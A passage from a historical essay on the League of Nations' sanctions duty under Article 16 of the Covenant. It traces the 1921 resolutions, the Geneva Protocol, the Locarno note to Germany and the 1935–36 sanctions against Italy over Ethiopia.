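The Assembly plainly departed from the Covenant by allowing gradual measures in resolutions 10 and 14, yet its amendment still required members to cut off "all" trade and finance "immediately". Even if every state had ratified the amendment, the resolutions would have been the only basis for a partial embargo.

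Resolution 4 is the best known of the nineteen, but it may have loosened the duty less than the resolutions on dates, postponements and gradual measures. To use resolution 4 as an excuse, a government had to deny in public that an invasion was a breach. Under those other resolutions, it could condemn the invasion, accept that Article 16 applied, and still do very little for months. None of the resolutions changed the legal obligation, because the Assembly could not amend the Covenant by recommendation. The original paragraph 1, with "immediately" and "all" still in it, remained the only binding text.

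## Attempts to restore or clarify the duty, 1921–1928

### The threat over Albania

In November 1921, Lloyd George invoked Article 16 against Yugoslavia, officially the Serb-Croat-Slovene State. His telegram, quoted in *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, asked for a Council meeting to agree on measures "in the event of" the Yugoslav government "refusing or delaying" to carry out its obligations. It did not ask League members to impose an embargo. Albania had belonged to the League since December 1920. If Yugoslavia was already at war with it in breach of the Covenant, a literal reading of Article 16 required every other member to impose an embargo immediately, without waiting for a Council meeting. Lloyd George treated the embargo as a penalty that the Council could withhold while Belgrade decided whether to comply.

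Governments also knew too little to act at once. *Albanian Dispute* (1921), a press cable of 8 November printed in a New Zealand newspaper, reported that Yugoslav forces held nearly all of northern Albania, possibly including the town of Alessio near the coast. Hansard (1921) records that Cecil asked in the House of Commons the next day whether the troops had reached the sea. The Foreign Office minister Cecil Harmsworth had no official confirmation that they had even reached Alessio, although his prime minister had already invoked Article 16.

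The Council met in Paris on 16 November, and Britain dropped its request because Belgrade had promised to respect the frontier. Lloyd George's threat of an embargo had achieved this without any automatic duty to impose one, and making the threat conditional probably helped. Yugoslavia could still avoid the embargo by withdrawing, whereas under a literal Article 16 the embargo would already have begun, with no rule for ending it. But the threat depended on Britain's choosing to make it, and if London had taken no interest, Albania would have had no way to make the other members act.

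Taylor reports that early in 1923 the Council's president, René Viviani, also warned another small state, Lithuania, to expect Article 16 if it kept violating its October 1920 armistice with Poland. That August Italy, which had a permanent seat on the Council, seized the Greek island of Corfu. The crisis seemed at first to call for Article 16, but the Conference of Ambassadors, a standing committee of the main Allied powers, arranged a settlement and the Council did not have to act. Both states that received a warning were small, though three cases are too few to prove a rule.

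### How the Geneva Protocol would have named an aggressor

Countries with a powerful neighbour could not rely on threats of this kind, and they would not reduce their armies until they knew who would help them. The League's first answer was the Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance of 1923. *Arbitration, Security and Reduction of Armaments* (Politis and Beneš, 1924) reports that eighteen governments approved it in principle. Others complained that it left each government to decide how far to disarm, that it did nothing for arbitration, and that the regional alliances it allowed might divide members into hostile groups. Britain was among those that rejected it.

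In September 1924 the British and French prime ministers, Ramsay MacDonald and Édouard Herriot, proposed a fresh attempt, and in less than a month two Assembly committees drafted the Protocol for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes, usually called the Geneva Protocol. Forty-eight members voted to recommend it and none voted against, according to *The Geneva Protocol* (Miller, 1925), a legal study by the American who, with Hurst, had prepared the Commission's working text of the Covenant. In the committees' official commentary, the Greek lawyer Nikolaos Politis explained the rules on arbitration and aggression, and Edvard Beneš explained those on sanctions.

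The Protocol first closed the gap in Article 15 of the Covenant. Signatories gave up all aggressive war, and every dispute had to end in a court judgment, an arbitral award or a unanimous Council decision. In the earlier border war example, State A could no longer invade lawfully three months after a divided Council report.

The harder problem was identifying the aggressor. Politis thought aggressors were easy to define, as states that resort to force in violation of their engagements. It is also fairly easy to check whether a state has broken an engagement. But once two armies are fighting, people may disagree in good faith about which attacked first.

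Politis rejected both unanimity and majority voting as ways to settle the question. If the Council had to be unanimous, one member, "be it in good faith or otherwise", could deprive the victim of all help. If a majority was enough, a state might have to bear the heavy costs of sanctions against a country it believed innocent. The committees therefore looked for facts that would identify the aggressor without a vote, and provided for votes only where those facts were missing.

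| Situation once fighting has started | Who counts as the aggressor | Council vote |
|---|---|---|
| A state has refused peaceful settlement or rejected its result | That state | None, though a unanimous vote can clear it |
| A state has violated the Council's orders against preparing for war | That state | The same |
| A state has ignored a ruling that the dispute is the other side's domestic affair, and has not asked the Council to mediate | That state | The same |
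| None of these applies and the Council agrees | The state the Council names | Unanimous, without the parties |
| None of these applies and the Council is divided | Any state that refuses or breaks an armistice | Two-thirds, to fix the armistice terms |

The first three rows are presumptions. They reverse the effect of the unanimity rule, because a Council member friendly to the attacker can no longer protect it by voting no. That member would need every other disinterested member to vote with it to clear the attacker.

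If State B had proposed arbitration and State A had refused and then invaded, State A would be presumed the aggressor from the first day, whatever it claimed about who fired first. In the original example, neither state had proposed anything, so it is doubtful whether State A had "refused" a peaceful procedure, and the Council would have to name the aggressor unanimously. If one member held out, the Council would have to order an armistice, and State A would become the aggressor if it refused and fought on.

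The armistice rule identifies the aggressor by how each side responds to an armistice rather than by who started the war. It works best when one side openly refuses to stop fighting. In correspondence printed in the New Zealand House of Representatives' *Protocol for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (1925), the Australian government pointed out the difficulty when both sides accept and fighting then resumes. The League would need its own people on the spot to find out who had broken the armistice, which the Australians thought might be impossible in a remote theatre. In that case, the Protocol would only have replaced the dispute over who started the war with a dispute over who broke the armistice.

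Once the aggressor was known, the Council had to call on the signatories to apply sanctions. Politis maintained that this step involved no voting, because the facts determined who the aggressor was and the Council merely had a duty to perform. Beneš, in his half of the same commentary, wrote that "the Council decides which party is the aggressor". The difference matters because the signatories were not obliged to impose sanctions until the Council called for them. If Council members disagreed about whether a state had refused arbitration, somebody would have to settle the point before the Council could issue a call. Politis claimed only that the system was "as automatic as it can be made", which seems about right.

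The Protocol also dealt with two problems that the Assembly had left open in 1921. A state that used force against an aggressor at the Council's invitation would have the legal rights of a belligerent, which gave its navy a much better claim to stop ships bound for State A. The Council would also declare when the sanctions had achieved their object, which provided a procedure for lifting the embargo after State A withdrew on day 60.

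### The discretion left by Article 11

Beneš argued that a government could evade the Covenant in two ways. It could ignore the Council's recommendations, which were not binding, or it could take advantage of the Council's failure to agree, which would prevent any declaration of aggression and so any obligation to apply military sanctions. He wrote that under the Protocol "both these loopholes are now closed."

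He was largely right about the second, since the presumptions and the armistice rule would usually determine the aggressor even when the Council was divided. The first was only half closed, because Article 11 of the Protocol limited what signatories had to do after the Council's call. Each had to co-operate "loyally and effectively" in resisting aggression, but only, in Beneš's summary, "in accordance with its geographical situation and its particular situation as regards armaments".

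Several delegations had asked for this limit because they thought their countries especially exposed or poorly armed. Beneš explained that a state could still judge how to carry out its obligations, but could no longer judge whether it had any. This was a real change from resolution 4 of 1921. State C, the coal customer in the border war, could no longer say that it had found no breach and therefore owed nothing.

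State C could still do very little. Article 11 of the Geneva Protocol mentions only geography and armaments, but Beneš's commentary added a state's economic and social condition, the nature of its population and its internal institutions, so State C could argue that its dependence on coal limited what it could contribute. The Council could advise on the best measures and the order in which to apply them, and governments could tell it in advance about their special circumstances, but nobody had authority to rule that a contribution was too small. Beneš called the duties "imperfect obligations", meaning that a state that failed to co-operate would violate the Protocol but face no penalty.

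Article 16 of the Covenant required a total embargo and left military help optional. Article 11 of the Geneva Protocol required both, but only as far as each state's situation allowed. A state that could lawfully have refused to send any cruisers under the Covenant would now have to make some loyal contribution, but it would no longer have to cut off all trade immediately if its situation did not allow it. Beneš wrote that the Protocol had confirmed the embargo and made it more definite. For a government that had already accepted that there was a breach, however, the new standard was easier to meet than the original paragraph 1 of Article 16.

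### Why Britain refused

MacDonald's government lost power within weeks of the Assembly's vote. His Conservative successor, Stanley Baldwin, asked the League for more time. He tried to arrange a meeting in London in March 1925 with the prime ministers of the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the British Empire. Most could not leave their parliaments, so they sent their opinions by telegram. On 3 March Baldwin told them that the Cabinet could not accept the Protocol. His foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, announced the refusal to the Council on 12 March.

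Chamberlain objected mainly that several great powers were outside the League. According to Taylor, he called it "most unwise" to add to members' liabilities without considering how far those absences had already weakened the Covenant's machinery. Canada had made the point more bluntly in correspondence published by the New Zealand House of Representatives, objecting to the "rigid provisions" for economic and military sanctions in every future war and mentioning the particular difficulty for a country next to the United States. Belligerent rights solved the legal problem of a blockade, but they would have increased the political difficulty because the Royal Navy would have used them mainly against neutral ships, many of them American.

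A second objection concerned the armed forces. The Protocol was supposed to make disarmament possible, but on 24 March Chamberlain told the Commons that the government's experts thought Britain could not meet its obligations "without increasing our existing forces" (Hansard, 1925). Under Article 11, no state had to contribute more than its armaments allowed. This standard excused weak and exposed countries, but it implied that a country with a large navy and no land frontier in Europe should do a great deal. Taylor similarly thought the burden of a naval blockade should fall on the leading naval powers in proportion to their strength and their closeness to the war.

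The Dominions had further reasons. South Africa thought it impossible to calculate what the Protocol might commit it to. Australia feared that the League would turn from a moral influence into "an organization for the imposition of pains and penalties". New Zealand worried that the Permanent Court might strike down its immigration laws, and even more that foreign judges might restrict Britain's wartime right to stop neutral ships. Its prime minister, William Massey, complained that the drafters had taken only three weeks over a document that would put the whole Empire at risk. He said that because Britain always kept its promises, it needed far more exact wording before it made one.

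In September Chamberlain told the Assembly that punishment might sometimes be necessary but that the fundamental principle was to prevent the offence, in a speech reported as *Britain and League* (1925). A supporter of the Protocol could have replied that making punishment certain is one of the better ways to prevent an offence, but the British evidently doubted that punishment would be certain while the United States was free to trade with the offender.

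The Protocol could still legally have come into force after the refusal. According to Miller, it needed thirteen ratifications, including those of any three of Britain, France, Italy and Japan, so Britain's was not essential. It would then have taken effect only once a disarmament conference had adopted a plan. By the time he wrote, sixteen states had signed and only Czechoslovakia had ratified. Few governments could have had much confidence in a blockade without the British navy. An Irish diplomat's report in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy says that, to the delegates from central Europe, Chamberlain's statement "felt like the pronouncement of a death sentence".

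### The same limit in the note to Germany

Seven months later, at Locarno, Britain accepted a much narrower guarantee. Germany, France and Belgium promised not to attack one another across their common frontiers, and Britain and Italy promised to help whichever country was attacked. Under the treaties, contained in the *Final Protocol of the Locarno Conference, 1925* (1925), the guarantors must come "immediately" to the victim's assistance if the Council finds a violation. If the violation is flagrant, each guarantor must help as soon as it "has been able to satisfy itself" that the attack was unprovoked and immediate action is necessary, without waiting for the Council to report.

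The guarantors could thus decide for themselves how to act in the first days of an emergency, but agreed to follow the Council's recommendation after that if every Council member except the combatants supported it. Britain had refused to make such a definite commitment to the whole League. It could make one here because it knew which frontiers it was guaranteeing and which states might attack across them.

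The treaty could come into force only when Germany joined the League, and Germany was reluctant to take on Article 16. The Treaty of Versailles had limited its army, and paragraph 3 of the article required members to let one another's troops through. In July 1925 the Horowhenua Chronicle (1925) carried a report from Berlin that Germany would join on conditions, one of which concerned troops marching across its territory at the Council's request. The British Foreign Office history *Locarno 1925* explains that the other powers therefore had to draft a collective note on the article.

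They admitted that they could not speak for the League, then told Germany how they themselves understood Article 16. Each member had to co-operate loyally and effectively against aggression, to an extent that was "compatible with its military situation" and took account of its geographical position. The formula comes almost word for word from Article 11 of the Protocol that Britain had rejected in March.

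The Protocol had also let signatories decide how much to do, but in return it took away their right to decide whether they had to act. The note kept this limit without taking away that right. Since resolution 4 still left each member to judge whether a breach had occurred, a government could now claim discretion over both whether it had to act and how much to do.

The note also gave exposed states more than the postponements that the Assembly had allowed in 1921. Under the Locarno formula, a member could cite its geographical and military situation as a permanent limit on its duty, apparently without asking the Council. The formula may have been meant mainly for troop contributions, which were optional anyway, but the note applied it to "the obligations resulting from the said Article", which include the embargo.

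The note could not legally reduce what Germany owed to members that had not joined in it, but it was politically hard to confine to Germany because it described the duty of "each State Member of the League". A press report of May 1936, *Interpretation of Article XVI*, shows that British members of parliament were still asking about the note more than ten years later. Its headline states that the government accepted the interpretation.

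Countries that wanted firmer promises made separate alliances, as Bourgeois had predicted in 1919. France and Poland signed one at Locarno, promising each other immediate help under Article 16 if Germany broke its new undertakings and attacked without provocation. If the Council failed to agree on a dispute and one of them then suffered an unprovoked attack, the other would help under Article 15(7). Bourgeois had criticized that clause for leaving states free to fight, but it now gave France a legal basis for defending an ally.

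### The legal position by 1928

In 1926 France returned to the subject in the commission preparing a disarmament conference, asking for methods that would let the Council enforce the Covenant as quickly as possible. The Belgian delegate Louis de Brouckère wrote a report on Articles 11 and 16. A committee of the Council took up his suggestions on Article 11, the League's general power to mediate in a crisis, but postponed considering what he had written about Article 16 and the legal force of the 1921 resolutions. On 8 December 1926 the Council asked the Secretary-General to gather what the League had already produced on Article 16. He issued the collection the following June as the League of Nations' *Reports and resolutions on the subject of article 16 of the Covenant* (1927).

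A new Committee on Arbitration and Security then asked three of its members for memoranda, which it received in February 1928. Politis (1928), in *Memorandum on Security Questions*, now advised against any general treaty. He thought that after the failures of 1923 and 1924, a third attempt would be useless and would damage the League's prestige. He recommended regional pacts on the Locarno model instead. Victor Rutgers, a Dutch politician, wrote the companion memorandum on Article 16, under instructions not to enlarge or reduce members' obligations.

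Rutgers found the legal position "far from satisfactory". Many states had ratified the 1921 amendments, but several Council members had not, so a few governments were holding up the whole reform. Taylor had attributed the delay to uncertainty about how far Article 16 now extended. A British amendment of 1924 was supposed to remove that uncertainty, but it also lacked the ratifications it needed. In 1921 the Assembly had also tried to prevent indefinite delays with an amendment under which any proposed change would lapse if it did not receive enough ratifications within twenty-two months, but too few states ratified that amendment.

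De Brouckère had shown that several of the nineteen resolutions rested on the amended text rather than the text still in force. Rutgers adopted his conclusion that neither the resolutions nor the unratified amendments could impose a new duty on a member or release it from an existing one. Resolutions that contradicted Article 16 had no legal force, while those that agreed with it showed how the Council and the Assembly intended to apply it.

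Rutgers did not apply this principle to each of the nineteen resolutions. Those that allowed members to postpone the embargo or apply it in stages are the hardest to reconcile with "immediately" and "all", and under his principle a government could not rely on them as a defence. Yet he also wrote that members should decide "what measures they can take", which is difficult to reconcile with an article that lists the measures and makes them compulsory.

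His treatment of individual judgment has a similar problem. He quoted resolution 4 and declared its doctrine "generally accepted", and there was good evidence for this. Beneš had argued in 1921 that only the Council could make the finding, but in 1924, describing the Covenant as it stood before the Protocol's changes, he wrote that members decided for themselves whether the Council's opinion was justified. If the leading opponent of the Dutch view had come to accept that it was existing law, few others can still have rejected it. The Assembly's vote for the Protocol, however, shows that members were at one point willing to recommend giving up the rule.

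Rutgers added that, even if the doctrine were not accepted, the Council had no text or sanction with which to compel a member that disagreed. The Council's lack of power does not show that the member would be legally right. Rutgers wrote that governments would be guided by "their own conception of their obligations", a sound prediction that readers could easily take as permission.

The rule could extend even to financial aid, which Finland had proposed for victims of attack. Under the scheme that the League's Financial Committee had worked out, members would jointly guarantee a loan to the victim, perhaps up to £50 million. They would deposit general bonds in advance and exchange them for specific ones when the Council approved a loan. Rutgers observed that because each government had to take part in the exchange, it could refuse to support a country that it regarded as the aggressor. He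 considered giving the Council control of the guarantee from the outset, so that each government would not have to make a separate decision in the middle of a war, but he reported technical difficulties and doubted that all states would agree.

### Whether a fixed test would force sanctions too early

Rutgers opposed any precise definition of "resort to war". He argued that a fixed test might oblige the Council and the members to declare that Article 16 applied while it was still unclear whether a war had begun, and while mediation might still stop the fighting. It might also lead them to name the wrong state as the aggressor in unforeseen circumstances.

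The best support for his argument came in October 1925, when Greek troops entered Bulgaria after a shooting on the frontier. The League's experts had listed invasion first among acts of aggression in preparing the 1923 draft treaty. If the Covenant had treated every invasion as a resort to war, members would have had to impose an embargo on Greece immediately. Instead, Bulgaria appealed to the League, and the Council's president, Aristide Briand, received the message by telephone an hour after it reached the Secretary-General. He intervened and the fighting stopped. The commission of enquiry concluded that he had "only just prevented" a dangerous military operation, and that saving a few minutes could avert a catastrophe. No embargo could have worked that quickly, and one might well have made it harder for Greece to back down.

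But the argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of Rutgers's memorandum. He had just said that members would follow their own view of their obligations and that no interpretation, "however authoritative", would settle what they did. If so, a definition could not force them to impose sanctions either. At most it would make refusal more embarrassing, which was what the supporters of a stricter rule wanted.

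The danger he described also comes more from the word "immediately" than from a fixed test. If a finding of breach on day 5 leads to an embargo on day 20, mediators have fifteen days to use the embargo as a threat, much as Lloyd George did over Albania. The 1921 resolutions had already moved toward such a delay by letting the Council recommend a starting date.

Not all fixed tests interrupt mediation. The Protocol's armistice rule is definite, but it makes a state the aggressor only if that state rejects or breaks a ceasefire. In the Greek case, neither side would have been the aggressor under this rule as long as both kept to the ceasefire. Politis, writing for the same committee as Rutgers, thought the idea deserved serious consideration for regional pacts. Rutgers's objection is therefore strong against a rule that imposes an immediate and total embargo on whichever state first uses force,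 but much weaker against definite tests in general.

Rutgers hardly weighed the risk that, without a definition, a government wanting to avoid sanctions could always say that mediation needed more time, and an invader could use that time to finish its conquest. He did recommend that, after a resort to war, the Council should declare whether a breach had taken place and which side had committed it, but he did not propose a deadline.

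### The committees that would not collect the data

Members could have prepared for an embargo without agreeing on any of this. Planning a blockade means identifying the goods a country imports, the states that supply them and the banks that finance the trade. The Geneva Protocol would have had the League study such problems in advance. In December 1926 the Council tried to start this work without the Protocol by asking the Secretary-General to collect precise information on members' economic and financial relations "with a view to a possible application of Article 16".

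He consulted the League's two expert bodies on the economy, and both declined to collect new information. The Financial Committee replied in October 1927 that such an enquiry might cause governments to misunderstand the purpose of the League's ordinary statistics, which served science and business, and it did not want to put that work at risk. A finance ministry might stop sending figures to Geneva if it suspected that the League would use them to plan a blockade of its country. The Committee proposed instead that members promise to supply information and experts once a crisis had begun.

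The Economic Committee answered in December. It thought the Council could already estimate from published figures how far each country depended on imports. But the Council lacked information about national plans for coping with an embargo, and the Committee had no power to investigate them. It suggested that each government keep this information ready and appoint experts in advance to explain it.

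Rutgers treated the two replies as equivalent, but the Economic Committee asked for considerably more. It wanted governments to prepare before a crisis and was willing to let the League use their material for preliminary studies, whereas the Financial Committee wanted nothing new until a crisis came. Rutgers preferred general preparation, meant to inspire confidence in the League, because he thought detailed plans for particular conflicts might provoke them.

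Both replies left the most useful information with the governments. The state facing an embargo knew the most about its likely effects and had every reason to keep its plans secret. Its main trading partners knew the next most, but they were also the members with the most to lose from a complete break. The Council would have to ask them for their figures after the war had started, by which time Article 16 required them to have already cut off the trade.

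## The duty tested over Manchuria and Italy, 1931–1936

Japanese forces began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931, and the League took seventeen months to reach a conclusion. According to the U.S. Department of State, the Assembly found against Japan on 24 February 1933 and repeated the recommendations of a commission of enquiry under the Earl of Lytton. Japan cast the only opposing vote, which did not count because Japan was a party to the dispute.

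The Assembly did not find, however, that Japan had resorted to war in breach of the Covenant. Paragraph 1 of Article 16 applies only to such a breach, so the members acknowledged no duty to impose an embargo. Instead, they agreed not to recognise the regime that Japan had set up in Manchuria and appointed an advisory committee to coordinate their policies, neither of which required them to give up any trade.

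Because each member could judge for itself whether a resort to war had occurred, any of them could have decided that Japan's conquest of Manchuria was one and imposed an embargo alone, but none did. A country acting alone would have lost trade and hardly hurt Japan, so the freedom to judge individually was of little use without a way to act together. Italy later used the precedent when its delegate, Pompeo Aloisi, asked why nobody had talked of sanctions in the Japanese case, according to minutes reprinted in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (Canada, Secretary of State for External Affairs, 1936).

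### How governments found Italy in breach

Italian and Ethiopian troops fought in December 1934 over the wells at Walwal, near the border of Italian Somaliland. Both countries belonged to the League, and in March 1935 Ethiopia asked the Council to examine the dispute under Article 15. The Council was still dealing with it on 3 October, when Italian troops crossed the Mareb River from the Italian colony of Eritrea into Ethiopia and Italian aircraft bombed the towns of Adowa and Adigrat.

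On 5 October the Council told a Committee of Six (Britain, Chile, Denmark, France, Portugal and Romania) to report within two days. The Committee asked whether a state of war existed and, if so, whether one side had resorted to war in disregard of Articles 12, 13 or 15. To answer the first question, it relied mainly on Italy's own announcements, including the proclamation ordering the troops across the river and the communiqués describing the bombing. It added that Article 16 could apply without a formal declaration of war.

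The Committee answered the second question by comparing dates. Article 12 required Italy to wait three months after the Council's report, but Italy had invaded before the Council even received the draft. This test worked almost perfectly because nobody had to decide who was to blame for Walwal. Aloisi argued that Ethiopia's mobilisation had forced Italy to defend its colonies. The Committee replied that a state may take security measures on its own territory without releasing its neighbours from their obligations under the Covenant.

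The Committee also wrote that when a member invokes Article 16, each of the others "is bound to consider the circumstances of the particular case". Under this rule, each member judged the case for itself and had a clear duty to do so.

The Council took up two reports on 7 October. It put the report on the dispute to a vote under Article 15, and all thirteen members other than Italy and Ethiopia voted for it. It did not vote on the report of the Committee of Six. Instead, the president, Enrique Ruiz Guiñazú of Argentina, asked each member for an opinion and then took note that fourteen, including Ethiopia, believed that Italy had begun a war in disregard of Article 12.

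The most likely reason for the difference is that only Article 15 excluded the parties' votes. A 1921 amendment would have excluded them under Article 16 as well, but it had never come into force. Italy could therefore have claimed a veto over a formal Council decision on the breach, but not over the opinions of thirteen other governments.

Ruiz Guiñazú then quoted the 1921 resolutions to remind the members that they could not neglect their duties under Article 16 without breaking their treaty obligations. He left out the preceding sentence, under which each member decides for itself whether there has been a breach, although he had just followed that rule.

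Aloisi protested that he had seen the report only that morning and that the Council had refused him a day to consult Rome. His complaint about procedure was fair, but the main facts came from Italian communiqués, and a day's delay would hardly have changed them.

When the Assembly met on 9 October, its president said that the League needed "the assent of each Government individually" and that he would not call a vote. He asked delegates who disagreed to speak and said he would treat silence as agreement. Austria and Hungary dissented that day, and Albania on the 11th. Aloisi objected that the rules did not allow the president to treat silence as consent, especially that of absent delegations.

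The delegates knew in advance that silence would be taken as consent, and they could speak until the last day, although a government's silence seems a thin basis for a duty as heavy as an embargo. Most of their governments put sanctions into force within weeks, which is better evidence of consent than anything they could have said in the Assembly.

### A wish and a conference

On 10 October the Assembly recommended that the members other than the two at war set up a committee to coordinate the measures "which they may severally contemplate". In the French text, the Assembly only expresses the wish ("émet le voeu") that they do so. *Dokumente zum Abessinienkonflikt*, a collection of documents in a German journal of international law, comments that the form and the wording reflect the members' legal independence under paragraph 1 of Article 16.

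Gilbert, the American consul in Geneva, sent Washington a fuller explanation the next day. In *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*, he reported that the Council and the Assembly had assumed that Article 16 placed its obligations directly on each state, so each state was responsible for deciding that sanctions were due and for applying them. The new Coordination Committee was therefore a conference of governments, not an organ of the League. Beneš, who in 1921 had wanted the Council alone to find a breach and order the penalties, now described the committee as "a kind of conference of states members".

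Gilbert thought this arrangement also had practical advantages. Nobody had to settle whether the committee should report to the Council or the Assembly, and Italy could not obstruct the committee by appealing to the League's rules of procedure. The committee could exclude Italy and Ethiopia. Austria and Hungary could stand aside without putting their membership in question, and Italy could stay in the League, as Britain and France wished.

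Some also suggested that states outside the League might find it easier to take part. The United States had little interest in doing so. On 9 October its Secretary of State had told the American delegation that the country was determined not to become involved in the war (*The Secretary of State to the United States Delegation at Geneva*, ibiblio, 1935).

*Procedure for Applying Sanctions* (1936), a note published by the American Society of International Law, lists the fifty-two states that sent delegations. They included Austria, Hungary and Albania, which had just dissented in the Assembly. At the first meeting, on 11 October, the Polish delegate asked whether Assembly credentials were valid in a body that was not part of the Assembly. The chairman, Augusto de Vasconcellos of Portugal, suggested that the heads of delegations write him a letter.

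A smaller group was to prepare the proposals. Pierre Laval of France suggested calling it the Committee of Initiative, but the Argentine and Swiss delegates did not want to join a body with "initiative" in its name. It became the Little Committee and later the Committee of Eighteen. Governments were willing to take part in sanctions, but several plainly did not want to appear to lead them.

### What the committee proposed

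The Coordination Committee adopted five proposals in nine days. The acceptance figures come from a survey by the committee's experts at the end of January 1936, which Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs reprinted.

| Proposal | Adopted | Days after the invasion | Governments accepting | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. No arms to Italy; an end to restrictions on arms for Ethiopia | 11 October | 8 | 52 | 50 |
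| II. No loans, credits or share issues for Italy | 14 October | 11 | 52 | 48 |
| III. No imports from Italy | 19 October | 16 | 50 | 44 |
| IV. No exports to Italy of transport animals, rubber and certain metals and ores | 19 October | 16 | 51 | 47 |
| V. Mutual support for countries that lost trade | 19 October | 16 | 46 | Not recorded |

The committee wanted the arms ban to begin at once and the financial measures by 31 October. It later chose 18 November for the trade measures, 46 days after the invasion began. Under a literal reading of Article 16, every member should have cut off all dealings with Italy by the evening of 3 October.

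The proposals also covered much less than Article 16. A member that followed all five could still sell Italy food, coal, oil and steel and keep its embassy in Rome, and none of the five called for navies to stop ships. The financial ban applied to people and companies in Italian territory but not to Italians living abroad, so the committee had in effect adopted the residence test that Switzerland had argued for in 1921.

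The sanctions on Italy were meant mainly to drain its gold and currency reserves, which it would have to use to pay for purchases abroad without exports or foreign loans. The peacetime pressure on civilians that Nicholas Mulder emphasises came mostly through the ban on imports from Italy, which took customers away from Italian farms and factories. Such a ban needs many participating countries, because an exporter who loses one foreign market will look for another.

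The fifth proposal carried out the promise of mutual support in paragraph 3 of Article 16. Governments were to replace Italian goods with goods from participating countries and to help any of those countries that had lost sales in Italy. Britain arranged support against reprisals through separate talks. According to a chronology reproduced by ibiblio, Britain told the committee in January 1936 that France, Greece, Turkey and Yugoslavia had promised to meet all their obligations arising from the sanctions.

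Delegates argued over what the export list omitted. Spain's delegate pointed out that the committee had banned iron ore but not iron or steel, and that as a result Italian foundry workers would lose their jobs while the army bought its steel abroad. The French delegate, Coulondre, replied that finished steel would cost Italy more than ore. He said League members did not control enough of the world's steel, oil or copper for an embargo on them to work.

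On 2 November the Canadian delegate, W. A. Riddell, proposed adding oil, coal, iron and steel to the list in principle. Belgium's delegate warned that Italy would use the notice to build up stocks, and Chile's delegate feared that countries outside the League would sell Italy more. On 6 November the Committee of Eighteen approved the extension, to begin only once conditions would make it effective. A subcommittee had already granted Yugoslavia an exception for some 1,600 waggons a year of lignite used to heat homes near the Italian border.

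As the Coordination Committee's session closed in early November, Laval said France would apply the Covenant loyally while it looked for a negotiated settlement. The British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, insisted that the decisions on sanctions would stand, according to another telegram from Gilbert. In January 1936 the Committee of Eighteen asked experts whether an oil embargo would be effective, but the members never imposed one. An American diplomat, in a dispatch reproduced by ibiblio, wrote that most delegates saw oil as the test of strength between the League and Mussolini. He thought they would feel morally obliged to act if the United States cut its own shipments.

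Article 16 required members to prevent outsiders' trade with an offender. Under the condition of effectiveness, the committee instead treated that trade as a reason for members to keep selling. This had no basis in the text, though it made commercial sense, since an American company might well have taken over any oil contract a League member gave up.

### From proposals to national law

On 16 October the Coordination Committee resolved that each country should apply the measures under its own public law. It added, according to *Dokumente zum Abessinienkonflikt*, that Article 16 obliged members to make sure they could act quickly enough. In 1921 the Assembly had urged them to pass the necessary laws, but many had still not done so.

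Ireland passed a new Act, whose schedule appears in the Irish Statute Book's *Proposals Adopted by the Co-ordination Committee*. The schedule reproduces the measures almost word for word, including the rule that goods made partly in Italy count as Italian unless at least 25 per cent of their value comes from later work elsewhere. It leaves out the committee's requests that governments send reports to Geneva, and the further forms of mutual support that the committee had asked them only to study. But it keeps the opening words of the first four proposals, which give the purpose of the measures as helping governments carry out their obligations under Article 16. The Irish text thus reflects the legal theory of 1935, in which the duty came from the Covenant, the committee suggested how to perform it, and the Irish parliament gave the suggestions legal force.

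Canada could act without a new statute. It banned arms exports on 31 October under its Customs Act, and its banks voluntarily stopped lending to Italy at the finance minister's request. For the other measures, the government used a 1919 law that let it carry out the peace treaties, which included the Covenant. An order of 15 November made violations punishable by up to two years in prison, and the trade bans began three days later. The order also let the customs minister demand certificates of origin for goods from Germany, Austria, Hungary, Switzerland and Albania, because traders could otherwise pass Italian goods off as products of those countries.

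Other governments were still waiting for their parliaments to act in January. Argentina, whose delegate had presided over the Council on 7 October, had only a draft bill for the import ban. Uruguay had not yet approved the financial or import measures, and Nicaragua had approved neither trade ban. Peru's import ban would apply only to goods that left Italy after 20 February. El Salvador accepted the proposals but considered it unnecessary to apply any except the import ban.

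### The states that declined and the demand for more

Once Germany's withdrawal from the League took effect on 21 October, 56 members remained besides Italy and Ethiopia. Fifty-two accepted the arms and financial measures, and four did not: Austria, Hungary, Albania and Paraguay. (These 52 were not the same as the 52 that had sent delegations to the Coordination Committee. Austria, Hungary and Albania attended and declined, while the Dominican Republic, Guatemala and El Salvador stayed away at first and later accepted, at least in principle.)

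The Austrian delegate said that his country was indebted to Italy for helping to protect its independence, and that Austria's economy was weak. He also cited the note to Germany from the Locarno conference, under which a member's duty depended on its situation. Hungary cited its exports to Italy, and Albania its alliance with Italy. None of the three claimed that Italy had kept the Covenant, though Hungary came closest by saying it had not had time to study the documents properly.

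Each member could judge for itself whether a breach had occurred, but a member that recognised one had to act. Austria and Albania did not deny Italy's breach, yet they gave only their reasons for doing nothing. No League body ruled those reasons inadequate.

Switzerland took a middle course. Giuseppe Motta told the Assembly that his delegation had tacitly accepted the finding and that Switzerland owed the other members its solidarity. But he said that neutrality limited its obligations and that it would judge those limits "in the full exercise of our sovereignty". The Swiss applied the bans on arms, credit and key exports, but not the general ban on imports.

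Other governments wanted to go further. Haiti's delegate, General Nemours, demanded that members apply the Covenant in full and told them never to forget that "one day we may be somebody's Ethiopia". The Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, arrived in Geneva on 14 October intending to demand the full application of paragraph 1, according to the New Zealand Herald report *League Action* (1935). He maintained that Austria, Hungary and Albania had failed to meet their obligations and that the League should examine their membership.

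The text of Article 16 supported Litvinov on both the total embargo and expulsion. Nothing came of the threat of expulsion, and one reason for choosing a committee outside the League had been to let dissenters keep their standing. The Soviet Union also softened its position on the measures. On 4 November its delegate agreed with Coulondre that an embargo on oil, coal and steel would have to wait until states outside the League co-operated.

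### Who ended the sanctions

By the summer of 1936 Italy had occupied Ethiopia and installed its own government. There was no rule for ending an embargo, so the members used much the same procedure as they had to begin one. On 4 July the Assembly invited the Coordination Committee to make recommendations to governments about the sanctions. Papers Past's *Assembly Adjourns* gives the vote as 44 to 1, with South Africa, Chile, Panama and Venezuela abstaining. Ethiopia cast the one vote against, and its delegate Ras Nasibu shouted "No", according to Papers Past's *Sanctions to Be Dropped*. Ethiopia could presumably have blocked a binding decision under the unanimity rule, but the text was only an invitation.
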